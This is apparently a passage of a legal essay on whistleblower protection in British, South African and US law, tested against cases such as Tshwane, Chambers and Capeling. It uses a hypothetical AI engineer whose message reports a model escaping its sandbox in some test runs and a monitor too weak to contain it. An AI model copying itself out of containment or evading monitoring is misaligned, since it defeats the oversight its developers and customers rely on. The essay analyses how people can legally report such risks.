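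An engineer who gives a percentage should also say what period or how many events it covers. In the AI engineer's message, the model copied itself out of the sandbox in 4 of 50 runs, or 8%, so an escape is unlikely in any single run. But if every run carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one escape in nine runs would be 1 − 0.92⁹, or about 53%. Real runs may not be independent, since a customer's firewall that stops one attempt may stop all nine.

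No reported British decision appears to have accepted the endangerment argument for a stated low probability. The closest is *Norbrook*, the case about sales staff driving in snow. Mrs Justice Slade said the information was that the staff "were being exposed to danger", and she did not ask how probable a crash was. The company's barrister had objected that the warning did not identify which staff were at risk, but she was not surprised that the worker had been no more specific, because conditions varied by day and place. But the Employment Appeal Tribunal was deciding only whether the emails were capable of qualifying, before a full hearing. Slade also once misquoted the Act, writing "damaged" instead of "endangered", so she was probably not choosing between the two ideas.

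Two other cases support the same conclusion. The judge in *Twist DX* discussed one in which a prison service employee had said, "I am under pressure and stress". The appeal judges could not see how this could mean anything except that her health and safety was being endangered, and the account of their reasoning includes no requirement to show that she would probably fall ill. In *Easwaran v St George's University of London* (2010), at the Employment Appeal Tribunal, Mr Justice Underhill thought it self-evident that exposing staff to a risk of pneumonia would make a breach of health and safety law likely. If he was right, an improbable illness can also support a claim under the entry for legal obligations, provided the employer has a duty to control the risk.

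The difficulty with the argument is that almost everything carries some risk. If any risk were a danger, a worker could claim protection for reporting a one-in-a-million chance of a sprained ankle. The reasonable belief requirement would exclude the most far-fetched examples, and in ordinary English "endangered" implies more than a trivial risk, but the case law sets no minimum level of risk. It would make sense for severity to count, so that a 1% chance of many deaths could be a danger even if a 1% chance of bruising was not. American judges consider the likelihood of harm together with its nature and timing.

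An employer could also point to another section of the 1996 Act, which protects some employees from dismissal for raising circumstances "harmful or potentially harmful to health or safety", and argue that Parliament knew how to refer to potential harm but chose different words for whistleblowers. That argument is weaker because "endangered" does not mean "probably going to be hurt". In *Twist DX*, Mr Justice Linden thought the two provisions were unlikely to produce different results on the issues before him, though neither side had argued that they would. The other section also has limits, such as normally requiring employees to go through a safety representative or committee if their workplace has one.

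### Missing contracts and a cold room

A worker who relies on present danger still has to connect the facts to the danger. Mrs Capeling failed to do so in *Capeling v TFX Group Ltd* (2026), an Employment Appeal Tribunal case. In March 2022 she became national sales manager for urology products at TFX, a medical device manufacturer. She said that in a video call on August 29 she told a manager that TFX had no written contracts with some of the contractors that dispensed its products, and that this put patients at risk. TFX dismissed her ten days later, near the end of her probation, citing poor performance.

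Two TFX witnesses told the employment tribunal that the missing contracts did not affect safety. They explained that TFX supplied the products on its standard terms when there was no special contract. The tribunal accepted this and found that a national sales manager knew or should have known those terms.

Lord Fairley dismissed her appeal in March 2026 on two grounds. First, she had given information about the contracts but had only asserted the danger to patients, without explaining how missing contracts led to it. The tribunal could therefore find that her statement lacked the factual content and specificity that *Kilraine* requires. Second, even if she believed that the missing contracts endangered patients, that belief was unreasonable for someone with her job and knowledge.

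The first ground leaves less room for general warnings than Lewis and Bowers wanted in *Whistling to no avail*. Capeling would probably have lost on the second ground even under their approach. She needed a fact that connected the paperwork to patients. If she had been able to say, for instance, that contractors without written contracts were ignoring product recalls, a manager would have had something to investigate.

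In *Mrs L Capeling v TFX Group Ltd*, a note for a trade union law firm, Jo Seery (2026) thinks the result might have been different if Capeling had made clear that TFX was breaching medical device regulations and had reasonably believed that the breach could harm patients. That is plausible, but naming a regulation would not by itself have rebutted the evidence that the contracts made no difference to safety.

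The employment tribunal had also said that Capeling "failed to establish" that anyone was in danger. This comes close to requiring proof, the mistake that Lord Fairley had corrected in *Bibescu* a month earlier. He let the *Capeling* decision stand because, on his reading, the tribunal had also found her belief unreasonable.

In *Easwaran* the missing connection was between cold and pneumonia. Dr Easwaran prepared bodies for anatomy teaching at a London medical school. In November 2007 the ventilation in the dissecting room was faulty, and a technician kept the windows open to clear fumes from the preserving fluid. Easwaran wrote to a manager that the room was "freezing" and that working there for hours might give him pneumonia. The employment tribunal dismissed this as opinion. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the letter did contain information, namely that the room was very cold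 and the technician would not close the windows. Easwaran still lost, because the employment tribunal had found that infection, not working in the cold, causes pneumonia, and the appeal judges agreed that his belief was unreasonable as well as wrong.

He might have done better with a smaller claim. An occupational health doctor later recorded that he had sinusitis, which he thought the cold was aggravating, and recommended that the school look at servicing the ventilation. But Easwaran told the appeal judges that sinusitis was easy to treat and that he was worried about pneumonia. An employee at an AI company can make the same mistake by predicting a catastrophe when the test results support only a prediction of more ordinary harm.

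The evidence a worker needs for such an inference depends partly on their expertise. In a 2011 case that Linden quoted in *Twist DX*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal imagined a healthy young man dying during a routine operation. A layperson might reasonably conclude that someone had been negligent. A surgeon who knows how often patients die in such operations might not, and should look at the records before accusing anyone. Linden left open whether this approach was consistent with *Chesterton*, but Lord Fairley applied it to Capeling.

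The AI engineer would therefore get credit for understanding the test results, but would also have to explain what follows from them. A model's escape from a customer's network is not itself on the Act's list of wrongs and dangers. Even if the engineer were right that an escape was probable, the message does not mention how an escaped copy could hurt anyone, and a tribunal could treat it the way Capeling's missing contracts were treated.

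## An engineer's opinion about future danger

South Africa's Protected Disclosures Act of 2000 is worded almost identically to the British Act. It covers a "disclosure of information" about the conduct of an employer or a colleague if the employee has "reason to believe" that it "shows or tends to show" a listed wrong, such as a likely danger to someone's health or safety. The leading decision on whether an expert's opinion can be information under this Act is *City of Tshwane Metropolitan Municipality v Engineering Council of South Africa* (2009), from the country's Supreme Court of Appeal. It concerned an engineer who warned that his employer was about to give dangerous work to people who could not do it safely.

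### Thirteen operators for 48 posts

Adrianus Weyers ran the power control centre of Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria. His system operators switched parts of the electricity network on and off and worked on it while it was live, at up to 132,000 volts. An operator's mistake could black out a suburb or the whole municipality. In 2005 only 13 of the centre's 48 operator posts were filled. Some operators worked 100 hours of overtime in a month, and the municipality itself blamed exhaustion for accidents.

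Weyers got permission to recruit a foreman and eight operators. He and three subordinates wrote a test for the foreman's job, and he used it for the operators too because he thought both jobs needed the same technical and safety knowledge. In the first round, four of the 13 operator applicants scored above 40%. All four were white, as were all the existing operators and foremen. The municipality had to meet goals under the Employment Equity Act, a law meant to correct the exclusion of black people and other groups from jobs under apartheid. In May the managers agreed to hire the four and advertise the other four posts again.

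Fifteen employment equity candidates applied in the second round. Even after Weyers added 10% to their marks, only one scored above 40% (42.22%), and only two others scored above 30%.

In August a new general manager, Benny Mahlangu, took over hiring. He cancelled the May agreement, ruled out white candidates and removed Weyers from the testing. He wrote that if black employees lacked skills, it was the fault of managers who had not given them experience. On August 29 he proposed to shortlist every black applicant. Their marks, without the added 10%, ranged from 2.22% to 32.2%. Mahlangu said that Eskom, the national electricity company, would train them, but Weyers checked the next day and found that nobody had arranged any training.

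Weyers had already asked the Engineering Council, the statutory body that deals with misconduct by engineers, what he should do. It told him that helping to appoint people he judged unfit for the work would be misconduct, and that he had to report any attempt to make him do so. On August 31 he wrote to the head of the electricity department, with copies to the Council and the Department of Labour. The municipality suspended him in November, and a disciplinary hearing found him guilty of sending those two copies without permission. The High Court in Pretoria barred the municipality from punishing him, and the municipality appealed.

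### Facts, opinions and forecasts in the letter

Weyers's letter mixed all the kinds of statement that this subject turns on.

| Passage in the letter | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Managers had decided to disregard his test marks and shortlist only black candidates, including some with the worst marks | Fact |
| Nobody had yet made arrangements with Eskom or found money for the training | Fact |
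| Staffing in the control section was "a mere 58%" | Fact |
| Academic qualifications alone are not enough for this work | Technical opinion |
| The shortlisted candidates are "incompetent" (from the heading) | Technical opinion, based on the tests |
| The training may take a long time or never happen | Forecast |
| The process "might" harm safety and service to the public | Forecast |
| Several laws and codes "could be contravened" | Forecast that depends on a legal opinion |
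| The shortlisting is "not in the best interest of the Council" | Value judgment |

His letter left out the most striking evidence, which was the test scores and the fact that 35 operator posts were empty. But it described a particular decision at a particular meeting, and explained that the decision was dangerous because operators without the right skills would be handling live equipment. The letter would probably have passed the test of factual content that the English Court of Appeal later set in *Kilraine*. The South African court therefore did not have to decide whether a bare opinion is enough, although some of its reasoning implies that it is.

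Weyers also wrote cautiously about the future, using "could" and "might". British judges had held in *Kraus* that "may" does not mean "likely", but the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa did not discuss Weyers's wording. It held that appointing a person without the necessary skills would be likely to endanger someone, given how dangerous the work was. It did not ask whether an electrocution or an explosion was more probable than not. The ruling gives some support to the argument that only the danger has to be likely, not the injury, though nobody had quantified the risk.

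### Why the opinion counted as information

The municipality argued that Weyers had disclosed only his opinion that incompetent people were about to be appointed. Acting Judge Wallis, writing for all five judges, replied that an opinion is itself a fact. He quoted Lord Justice Bowen's statement in the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885) that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". Company directors in that case had borrowed money from the public after misstating how they intended to use it, and Bowen meant that people can lie about their intentions as they can about anything else.

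The comparison does not prove as much as Wallis needed. The lenders in *Edgington* wanted to know what the directors intended, so the directors' state of mind was itself at issue. The Department of Labour needed to know whether the new operators would be safe, and Weyers's belief mattered only as evidence of that. A passer-by's belief that the candidates were incompetent would also have been a fact, but it would not have tended to show any danger.

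Wallis next explains why Weyers's opinion was different. Whether someone has the skills for a dangerous job is a question of fact, but before they start work, the only evidence is tests and the judgment of people who know what the job requires. If the law had insisted on more direct evidence, the municipality would have had to put the candidates to work on the live network first. An AI evaluator judging an unreleased model is in a similar position. This argument covers fewer opinions than the first, because it applies only when the speaker is qualified to judge and nobody can yet observe the answer directly.

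Wallis also thought the municipality's "narrow and parsimonious" reading of "information" would defeat the purpose of the Act, because employers could use the threat of discipline to stop employees from giving honest opinions to people entitled to hear them. The Act's preamble refers to accountable and transparent government, and South African courts must give full weight to such constitutional values when they interpret legislation. The municipality had suggested that the Act's purpose was to have disclosures investigated. Wallis accepted that Parliament no doubt hoped for this, but said it was not a stated purpose of the Act, which aims to protect employees from retribution. The British Act, by contrast, also aims to get problems investigated. This matters because there is less reason to demand details that a manager can check if the main aim is to protect the speaker.

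The municipality then argued that the letter merely expressed a disagreement between Weyers and his employer. Wallis answered that, if so, the disagreement itself was the information. The qualified engineer who ran the control centre disagreed with management and the human resources department about whether the new operators would be able to do the work. Wallis called this "a most important item of information". It could lead the Department of Labour to inspect the centre and the Engineering Council to step in to protect the public and its member.

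This is the most persuasive part of the judgment, because an official who knows little about electricity can decide that someone should check, without having to decide that Weyers is right. It also answers the objection that he was merely attacking a hiring policy. The court took no view on the Employment Equity Act or on whether Weyers or Mahlangu had the better approach to appointments. A municipality may be free to choose its hiring policy, but a regulator still needs to know if the responsible engineer thinks the result will be unsafe.

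The argument would be weaker if the experts had been divided. Weyers's immediate superior shared his concerns, and the judgment mentions no engineer who thought the shortlisted candidates were ready. Someone could have argued against the test. One of Weyers's subordinates had thought it might be too hard for operators, and in the first round Weyers had been willing to interview everyone who scored above 31%, though he warned that they might be "a huge risk". The best black candidate in the second round reached that mark without the added 10%. If several engineers had argued against the test, the regulator would still have learned of a disagreement, but that would have been weaker evidence of danger.

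### The decision that the court disapproved

The municipality had relied on *CWU v Mobile Telephone Networks*, a 2003 Labour Court decision. A supervisor at MTN, a mobile phone company, suspected that managers were favoring one temporary staffing agency. *Dare I blow the whistle?* reports that he raised this at a meeting and then sent two emails to several employees and managers, including the chief executive. MTN suspended him and charged him with, among other things, insinuating that its managers were corrupt.

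The Labour Court refused to stop the disciplinary hearing. As the case note *Communication Workers Union & Others v Mobile Telephone Networks (Pty) Ltd* explains, the court found that the only information the employee had offered was that his office used a single agency. It said the rest was "subjective opinion", not information. Wallis wrote in a footnote that "the judgment is wrong" if it held that a subjective opinion cannot be information.

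He did not say that MTN should have lost. The Labour Court also ruled against the supervisor because he had ignored the company's reporting procedures, which included a confidential hotline, and had spread the accusation widely without showing a reasonable belief that it was substantially true. Worklaw's *Public Newsletter* summarizes the finding as "expressions of opinion without a factual basis", and the lack of a factual basis is still a good reason to reject such a claim. An office might use one agency because a manager is taking bribes, or because the agency is cheap. The supervisor had given no reason to prefer the first explanation, whereas Weyers had tested the candidates.

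### What still excludes weak reports

If every opinion counts as a fact, the Act has to exclude weak reports mainly by requiring reason to believe. Lewis and Bowers want British tribunals to do the same. A disclosure to the employer must also be made in good faith.

Weyers had to satisfy more conditions because he had written to outsiders under section 9 of the Act, which resembles the British rules for going to the press. He had to reasonably believe that the information and any allegation in it were "substantially true", and he could not be acting for personal gain. He also had to meet at least one further condition, such as having already told his employer without result, or reporting something exceptionally serious.

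The municipality argued that Weyers had not made an earlier disclosure, because his managers had always known his views. Wallis gave the example of an employee who tells a managing director that the company is paying bribes. If the director had approved the bribes, the municipality's argument would mean that the employee had disclosed nothing and so could not go on to warn the victims. Employees would then have less protection when their employer was more at fault. Wallis found that Weyers had met the condition of an earlier disclosure, and that the danger was also exceptionally serious, since the municipality had said in its own advertisement for the jobs that lives were at risk.

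But the municipality's lawyer conceded that Weyers had acted in good faith and reasonably believed that what he wrote was substantially true, so the court never had to explain how an opinion can be "substantially true". If the information is only that Weyers held the opinion, it is true whenever he is sincere, and the truth condition would exclude only liars. To exclude anyone else, the condition must apply to what he believed, which was that the candidates lacked the skills.

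In *Beaurain v Martin N.O. and Others* (2014), a later judge, in the Cape Town Labour Court, did look at the content of the belief. Johan Beaurain, an electrician at the city's Groote Schuur Hospital, believed that the air conditioning was drawing foul air from broken toilets on the service floors and blowing it into the wards. After an earlier complaint, the doctor in charge of staff health had inspected one such area with a nurse and a safety officer and concluded it was not a health hazard. Beaurain posted photographs and accusations on Facebook and ignored two written orders to stop, and the hospital dismissed him.

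The judge thought Beaurain honest and passionate, but held that his belief was no longer reasonable once the doctor had investigated and answered him. The judge also found it unreasonable to publish on the internet while the hospital was dealing with the valid complaints. The comparison with digestion shows only that Beaurain was sincere, which did not help him. Like the underwriter Argence-Lafon in London, he kept repeating a technical opinion after someone better qualified had rejected it. The hospital was partly to blame, because it had begun a program to repair and maintain the toilets without telling him.

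The requirement of reason to believe can also exclude vague value judgments. In *National Institute for the Humanities and Social Sciences (NIHSS) v Lephoto* (2019), decided by the Labour Appeal Court of South Africa, the institute's chief financial officer had reported that its chief executive had a "questionable relationship" with a Deloitte consultant. When the board asked what he meant, he said the two were on first-name terms and often in contact, and that the consultant should have reported to him instead. But the contract put the consultant under the chief executive's direct supervision, and the public finance legislation the officer relied on did not apply to the institute. The judges held that he had no reason to believe his complaint showed a crime or a breach of duty. An English tribunal might have rejected "questionable relationship" as too vague to be information, as in *Kilraine*.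 The South African judges reached the same result after considering what he knew and how he explained himself, which is close to the method Lewis and Bowers recommend for Britain.

### How later courts have read the case

Some of the older caution survived the *Tshwane* judgment at first. In a 2010 article, *The Protection of Whistle-Blowers in the Fight Against Fraud and Corruption*, Botha names the judgment as one of two South African whistleblowing cases that stand out. But Botha also repeats the statement from the MTN case that a disclosure should at least appear to be "carefully documented and supported", and says that relying on untested hearsay is open to criticism.

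Two years later, South Africa's Labour Appeal Court took a more generous view in *Radebe and Another v Premier, Free State and Others* (2012). Ntombi Radebe, an education official, and Veronica Dhlamini, a primary school principal, had sent the President, the national education minister and others eight pages alleging nepotism and fraud in their provincial education department. Many passages began with phrases such as "speculations are". The Labour Court rejected their claim because a reason to believe had to rest on facts and "not baseless speculations or opinion". Judge Mlambo, who had also sat in the *Tshwane* appeal, quoted its warning against a narrow reading and reversed the decision. He held that "tends to show" means only that the information suggests wrongdoing, and that a belief based on opinion or hearsay can be reasonable "depending on its reliability".

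Mlambo's test is more useful than the argument that an opinion is a fact, which he did not quote. Under his test, a court asks how much an opinion is worth, which depends on who holds it and why. According to the summary at the head of the judgment, information may be opinion but "must be based on some facts". Radebe and Dhlamini had some facts, since they named the posts and described who had moved into them. On this reading, South African law is closer to *Kilraine* than Wallis's remark about opinions suggests, though it is more tolerant of guesswork. According to the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Employment Alert* (2018), the Labour Appeal Court took the same approach in a 2018 case against the gas company Afrox, holding that even a "hearsay opinion" could be reasonable if it was reliable enough.

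A complaint similar to Weyers's, but easier to check, reached the Labour Court in February 2026. According to the lawyers Whyte and Motlhaping, an employee complained that his employer had given a post to an unqualified candidate, and he produced her CV to show that she did not meet the advertised requirements. Anyone can compare a CV with an advertisement, but only an engineer could tell whether Weyers's candidates could safely work on a live network.

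One later decision is hard to reconcile with *Tshwane*. Caroline McEvoy was finance chief and a director of a company that traded in gold coins. In November 2014 her lawyer wrote to the board that the company was using coins it held for customers and did not intend to pay some of the rent it owed. The letter also gave her opinion that the company should urgently seek business rescue, a legal process for companies in financial trouble, to avoid likely liquidation. The company made her redundant the next month. In *Goldgro (Pty) Ltd v McEvoy* (2018), the Labour Appeal Court of South Africa held that the letter was not a protected disclosure. The other directors already knew every fact in it, and had banned the use of customers' coins four days earlier. The court called the letter a "contrived attempt to bully" the board into adopting her point of view.

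Wallis had rejected the argument that an employer's knowledge prevents a disclosure, and he had treated an expert's disagreement with management as information in itself. By that reasoning, the board of a failing company might learn something important from its finance chief's written opinion that the company needed rescue. The best explanation for the different result is that McEvoy was writing to fellow directors about decisions they were already making together, while Weyers wrote to outside bodies that did not know about the dispute and could intervene. But this explanation is incomplete, because Wallis also counted Weyers's earlier objections to his own managers as disclosures. An expert who has lost the argument inside the organization therefore has a stronger claim under *Tshwane* when telling a regulator about the disagreement than when repeating the objection to the same managers,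 provided the expert meets the stricter conditions for going outside.

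## A police chief's warning about staff shortages

The South African judges treated Weyers's disagreement with his managers as information in itself. American courts are warier of such disagreements, because the law leaves policy to the officials entitled to make it. The leading case on when a policy disagreement is also a warning of danger concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police. It went back and forth for seven years between the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals by federal employees, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which reviews the Board's decisions.

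### The interview and the email

The Park Police patrol federal parks and parkways in and around Washington. In 2003 the Department of the Interior began requiring four officers at all times outside the Washington Monument and the Lincoln and Jefferson memorials, up from one or two. Chambers's department had 620 people. She spoke to a *Washington Post* reporter on November 20, and the article appeared on December 2.

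In 2006, the Merit Systems Protection Board reprinted much of the article in its first decision on the case. Chambers had told the reporter that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. She said residents were complaining that homeless people and drug dealers were taking over smaller parks again. She thought she needed perhaps 1,400 officers. Her "greatest fear" was that a visitor or employee would come to harm, or that "we're going to miss a key thing at one of our icons".

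On the day of publication she also emailed Deborah Weatherly, who worked for the House of Representatives subcommittee that handled the department's budget. Chambers wrote that officers "had to turn our backs on drunk drivers" because an arrest would take two of them off the street. She wrote that the staffing crisis "will almost surely result in the loss of life" or the destruction of a national symbol.

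Her supervisor, Donald Murphy, told her that evening not to give interviews without approval. He put her on leave three days later, and the department dismissed her in July 2004 on six charges. An administrative judge upheld four of them. Two were about the interview, one for publicly discussing security and one for disclosing confidential budget talks. The other two were for disobeying instructions and bypassing Murphy earlier in 2003.

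### Is a risky policy a danger or a debate?

In 2006 a majority of the Board called the case "a classic policy disagreement" and upheld the dismissal. The majority had a serious argument. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress and the department had decided to concentrate on the monuments and wanted local police to take over some patrols and drug investigations. A 2001 study supported this plan, finding that the Park Police spent about 15% of their time on activities that were often outside the park service's mission. The force's budget had also doubled in four years. Moving police from one place to another nearly always raises the risk somewhere. If each of those risks were a reportable danger, a police chief could claim protection for opposing almost any budget.

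The majority therefore held that a statement about a risky policy qualifies only if the policy's legitimacy is "not debatable among reasonable people". Reasonable people could defend guarding the monuments against terrorists, so Chambers lost. Barbara Sapin, the dissenting member, objected that employees would now have to show that their superiors had not thought hard enough about a danger. She wrote that policy decisions lie behind virtually all public dangers, and that even the most thorough study cannot rule a danger out.

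The Federal Circuit agreed with her about the test when it decided the appeal, *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008). Judge Prost explained that the majority had taken its test from a case about gross mismanagement, a separate entry on the statutory list. A lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only when the error is beyond reasonable debate. Sapin had traced this strict standard to 1989, when Congress replaced "mismanagement" with "gross mismanagement". The entry for danger has no such history, and an employee who reports a danger does not have to show that the policy behind it was wrong. Even Judge Mayer, who dissented in part and would have upheld the dismissal, accepted that employees may report a substantial and specific danger that results from a legitimate policy.

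This distinction matters for value judgments. Someone who calls a release "reckless" would probably have to show gross mismanagement, which is hard because most decisions about risk are debatable. They could instead say that the release will endanger people, which leaves open whether its benefits are worth the danger.

### Likelihood, timing and the nature of the harm

The judges sent the case back to the Board with guidance on when a danger is "substantial and specific". Two factors bear on whether it is *specific*. The first is how likely the harm is, and a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify. The second is when the harm may occur, and harm in the near future supports protection much more than harm in the distant future. The nature of the harm, meaning its potential consequences, bears on whether the danger is *substantial*.

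In deciding whether a danger is specific, the court considers how likely the harm is and how soon it could happen. In ordinary English, a danger is specific if someone can say what it is, however remote. Under the court's usage, an employee could describe a catastrophe in detail and still fail to report a specific danger, because the catastrophe was improbable or decades away.

The court did not decide whether very grave consequences can make up for a low probability, but a 1978 Senate report it quoted suggests that they can. According to the report, the law would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained in general terms that the agency was not doing enough for the environment. The engineer's allegation is a technical opinion that implies a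 forecast, and it has the same form as the AI engineer's statement that "the monitor is not good enough to contain this model". A reactor with a poor cooling system might well run for years without an accident. If Congress wanted to protect the engineer anyway, "improbable" should not exclude every harm with less than an even chance of happening, although the British reading of "likely" in *Kraus* would exclude them. The court gave no figure, though, so an employee who puts the chance of disaster at 2% cannot be sure of protection.

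The judges also repeated a rule from *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), that an employee is not protected for disclosing "a danger only potentially arising in the future". Herman was a prison psychologist who complained that his prison had no suicide watch room. The prison had an informal agreement to use one at a hospital next door, and the only danger he described was that the room might not be available if someone "dropped the ball".

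### Her statements, one by one

The Merit Systems Protection Board now had two members, who disagreed in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2009) about whether Chambers's statements were protected. Chairman Neil McPhie found that several were, but thought the department would have dismissed her regardless. Vice Chairman Mary Rose found that none were, reasoning that limited funds predictably increase risk in one area or another and that Chambers had described only general categories of harm. Both voted to uphold the dismissal, and Chambers appealed again.

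This time, in *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit looked at particular sentences. Judge Dyk held that Chambers's statement about accidents on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway was protected. More accidents seriously endanger the public, and Chambers had named the cause, the cut from four officers to two. The harm was neither vague nor speculative, since "it had already occurred".

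That sentence combined facts with an expert's inference. Anyone can count accidents and officers, but the claim that a shortage of officers caused the accidents is an inference, since drivers might have been speeding more for some other reason. The court asked only whether Chambers's belief about the cause was reasonable, and it gave two reasons to think so. Murphy had acknowledged that changes in police staffing could affect traffic safety, and Chambers had expertise in public safety and knew the area. Her expertise counted in her favor, although the statutory test does not mention expertise. She also did not need a statistic. The newspaper had reported 706 accidents on the parkway from January to October, more than in any of the previous four full years, but McPhie had disregarded the number because the newspaper attributed it to "police".

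Chambers had less success with the budget figure. The newspaper reported that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, at a time when budget requests were confidential. She argued that the figure was part of her overall warning, because a lack of money had caused the shortage of officers and the shortage had caused the danger. The judges replied that she had alleged no danger in connection with the number itself. They seem right, since a reader could understand why two officers were too few without knowing how much she had requested. An AI engineer who reports alarming test results and adds confidential details of the company's spending would risk having no legal protection for disclosing those details.

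The court did not decide whether her other statements about safety were protected, including everything in the email to Weatherly. It did not need to, because the department had supported its charge about public remarks with a single paragraph. That paragraph quoted the sentence about accidents, her remark that there were not enough officers to protect the city's green spaces, and a passage describing plans for unarmed guards at the monuments. Since the paragraph relied on a protected statement, the whole charge failed. Chambers therefore avoided punishment for the other two passages, which might not have qualified for protection themselves. A department could avoid this result by charging each remark separately.

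In January 2011 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which had two new members, ruled on most of what remained in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*.

| Statement | Kind of statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents have increased on a parkway with two officers instead of four | Fact, with an implied opinion about the cause | Protected (court, 2010) |
| She has asked for $8 million more for next year | Fact | Not protected (court, 2010) |
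| Residents complain that drug dealers are taking over smaller parks | Fact, reported by others | Protected (Board, 2011) |
| "There's not enough of us to go around" to protect green spaces | Technical opinion | Protected, because the drug dealing supports it (Board, 2011) |
| Officers work 12-hour shifts with few bathroom breaks | Fact | Not protected (Board, 2011) |
| Her "greatest fear" is harm or death to a visitor or employee | Fear about the future | Not protected (Board, 2011) |
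| Officers have turned their backs on drunk drivers | Fact | Protected (Board, 2011) |
| People traveling on the parkways are "in jeopardy" | Technical opinion | Protected, because the drunk drivers support it (Board, 2011) |
| The crisis "will almost surely result in the loss of life" | Forecast | Not protected (Board, 2011) |
| Unarmed guards will soon start work at the monuments | Fact about plans | Not decided by the court or the 2011 Board |

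Whether a statement qualified did not depend on whether it was a fact or an opinion. The 12-hour shifts were a fact that anyone could check, but the statement about them did not qualify because Chambers had given no example of a tired officer missing something important. "In jeopardy" was an opinion, but it qualified because the same email explained the danger. The Board let specific statements support a general one only when both were about the same danger. It held that more drug dealing in the parks did not make it reasonable to predict that a visitor or employee would be killed there.

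The ruling on drunk drivers is the most useful one for people who warn of harm before it happens. Chambers had not mentioned any crash caused by a drunk driver whom officers had let go. The Board still wrote of a danger "that has already occurred", because drunk drivers were already on the road and the police were already failing to arrest them. This is close to the argument that exposing people to a risk is itself a present danger. That argument has not yet been tested in Britain for a risk whose stated probability is low.

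The Board was harsher on the same email's prediction of death or destruction, which it found "too speculative" because Chambers had given no information by which anyone could judge it. It accepted that such a prediction might be reasonable below a certain staffing level, but saw nothing to show that she reasonably believed the force had reached that level. Yet the email had also explained that officers were letting drunk drivers go, which is a fairly good reason to expect a death. Her mistake was probably to attach the prediction to the whole staffing crisis, and to add the loss of a monument, when her evidence was about the parkways. Writing "almost surely" did not help, because nothing in the email supported that degree of confidence.

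Because some of her statements were protected, the department had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without them. The Board found that the department had not proved this. Murphy had asked for a disciplinary document on the day the article appeared, months after the disobedience in the remaining charges. The Board ordered the department to reinstate her with back pay, and the Associated Press (2011) reported that she would return to her post on January 31.

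### Body armor and nuclear convoys

The 2010 judgment cites two cases in which employees who had warned about the future succeeded, at least in part. If whistleblower law covered only past or present harm, it would be of little use to people who make predictions.

Braga designed body armor for the Army. He warned that actual anti-personnel mines were much more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for, and that soldiers who relied on the armor would be in grave danger of being killed or maimed. The Board held in 1992 that his warning was protected. The accounts of the decision do not mention any soldier who had already been hurt while wearing the armor.

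Julie Johnston worked at the National Nuclear Security Administration, in an office that trains armed staff to protect and transport nuclear weapons. Courthouse News reports that in January 2006 her supervisors planned to take safety duties away from trained managers and give them to other employees, who in her view "lacked appropriate education and experience in safety management". Her warning closely resembles the one Weyers had given in Tshwane a few months earlier. She added that the work involved exercises in extreme weather with live ammunition, and that people had already been seriously injured in them. The Board refused to hear her case. In 2008 the Federal Circuit reversed that decision because her allegations were sufficient for the Board to have jurisdiction, according to the opening of the judgment on Leagle. The ruling allowed her a hearing, where she would still have had to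 prove that her disclosure was protected.

Taken literally, the rule from *Herman* would exclude both warnings. The new safety staff had not yet started when Johnston first objected, and the soldiers in Braga's warning would be in danger when they relied on the armor. Judges and Board members have tried in several ways to explain how these cases differ from Chambers's predictions.

In 2006 the Board's majority said that Chambers was challenging a considered decision, and that there was no sign Braga had been doing the same. Sapin replied that the *Braga* decision contained nothing about how carefully the Army had set its standard because this was irrelevant. The 2008 judgment supports her because it removed the quality of the policy from the test for danger.

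Judge Mayer contrasted the "real-world" danger from mines with the "unnamed, unidentified, hypothetical criminal actors" whom Chambers feared. But Braga could not have named the enemy who would lay the mines either. Mayer also wrote the judgment in *Johnston*, where the danger was a hypothetical accident to trainees under a less qualified supervisor.

McPhie offered a better explanation in 2009, when he wrote that the successful employees had given detailed facts that others could use to judge their predictions. Braga compared two levels of threat, and an engineer could check whether armor made for the lower one would stop the stronger mines. But McPhie went too far when he added that the facts in both cases made the peril "almost inevitable". Injury may be almost inevitable for a soldier who steps on a mine too powerful for the armor, but a training exercise with a less qualified safety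 officer might well end without an injury.

The cases that employees lost mostly fit his explanation. One security guard complained that guards could load only three of the four shells their guns would hold, but described no past incident or particular threat that made this dangerous. Another complained of poor training but identified no harm that had resulted or was likely to result. Johnston also complained about inadequate training, but she could point to live ammunition and earlier injuries. The danger Herman warned of depended on an arrangement failing, and he did not allege that it had failed.

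On this reading the line is reasonably consistent, but the wording of the *Herman* rule describes it badly. The rule should exclude a future danger because nobody can tell from the disclosure how or why it would arise, not merely because it lies in the future. The 2010 judgment supports this reading, because it accepts harm that is "likely to result in the reasonably foreseeable future". The hard cases are those with incomplete facts. Chambers had said that she had 620 people and needed perhaps 1,400 officers. The Board did not discuss that gap when it rejected her predictions. It could have replied that her gap showed only how many officers she wanted, whereas Braga's showed when armor would fail.

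### The policy exclusion and a nuclear detection satellite

In 2012, Congress added the exclusion for communications about lawful policy decisions, with an exception for the listed wrongs and dangers. The amendment therefore leaves an employee who warns of danger in roughly the same position as the 2008 judgment did. A memo that opposes a policy is protected if it reveals a substantial and specific danger. If it reveals neither such a danger nor another listed wrong, it would be unprotected even without the exclusion.

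The Federal Circuit applied the exclusion to a forecast by Vaughn Standley, an engineer who, like Johnston, worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration. Standley worked on satellite instruments that detect nuclear explosions. In 2014 he told his supervisor that there was "a need to field" a new version of one, called SABRS3. The supervisor was considering ending its funding and did not want the agency to keep paying for it for 20 years. Standley later did not get a director's job and claimed this was retaliation for supporting the program.

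In *Standley v. MSPB* (2017), Standley argued that dropping SABRS3 would break a 2008 law requiring the Secretary of Defense to maintain the country's ability to detect nuclear explosions from space. The Federal Circuit held that the duty belonged to a department other than his own and that the law did not require any particular technology. It considered whether to fund SABRS3 a discretionary policy decision in which several agencies had a say.

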